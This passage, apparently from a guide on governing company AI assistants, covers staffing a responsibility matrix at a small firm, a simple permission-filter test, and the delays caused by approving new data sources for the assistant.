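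At a small firm, such as an insurance broker with 40 staff and one IT manager, the same person might be accountable in all thirteen rows. For companies with fewer than 200 employees, OWASP suggests a group of five to seven people, in which a security analyst doubles as the AI specialist, an outside lawyer helps part-time and an outside firm watches for attacks around the clock. The broker could also buy a ready-made assistant, which would move cleaning, filtering and most of the logging to the supplier.

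The record column is still useful as a checklist when the same person is named for every job. Only the filter test is worth giving to someone else. An office manager can do it in an hour by signing in as a junior employee and asking the system what the directors earn.

Approvals slow delivery. Suppose Brackwater connects 24 new sources a year and each approval takes three working days. Approving every source individually would add 72 working days of waiting. If the owners clear ordinary internal sources in advance, and only the six that contain sensitive data or strangers' text need individual approval, the total falls to 18. The developers on those six projects will still notice the delay more than anyone notices a leak that was prevented. Owners should have five days to reply, after which the decision should pass to the business owner. A missed deadline should never count as approval, because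 the register would then fill with sources that nobody had looked at.
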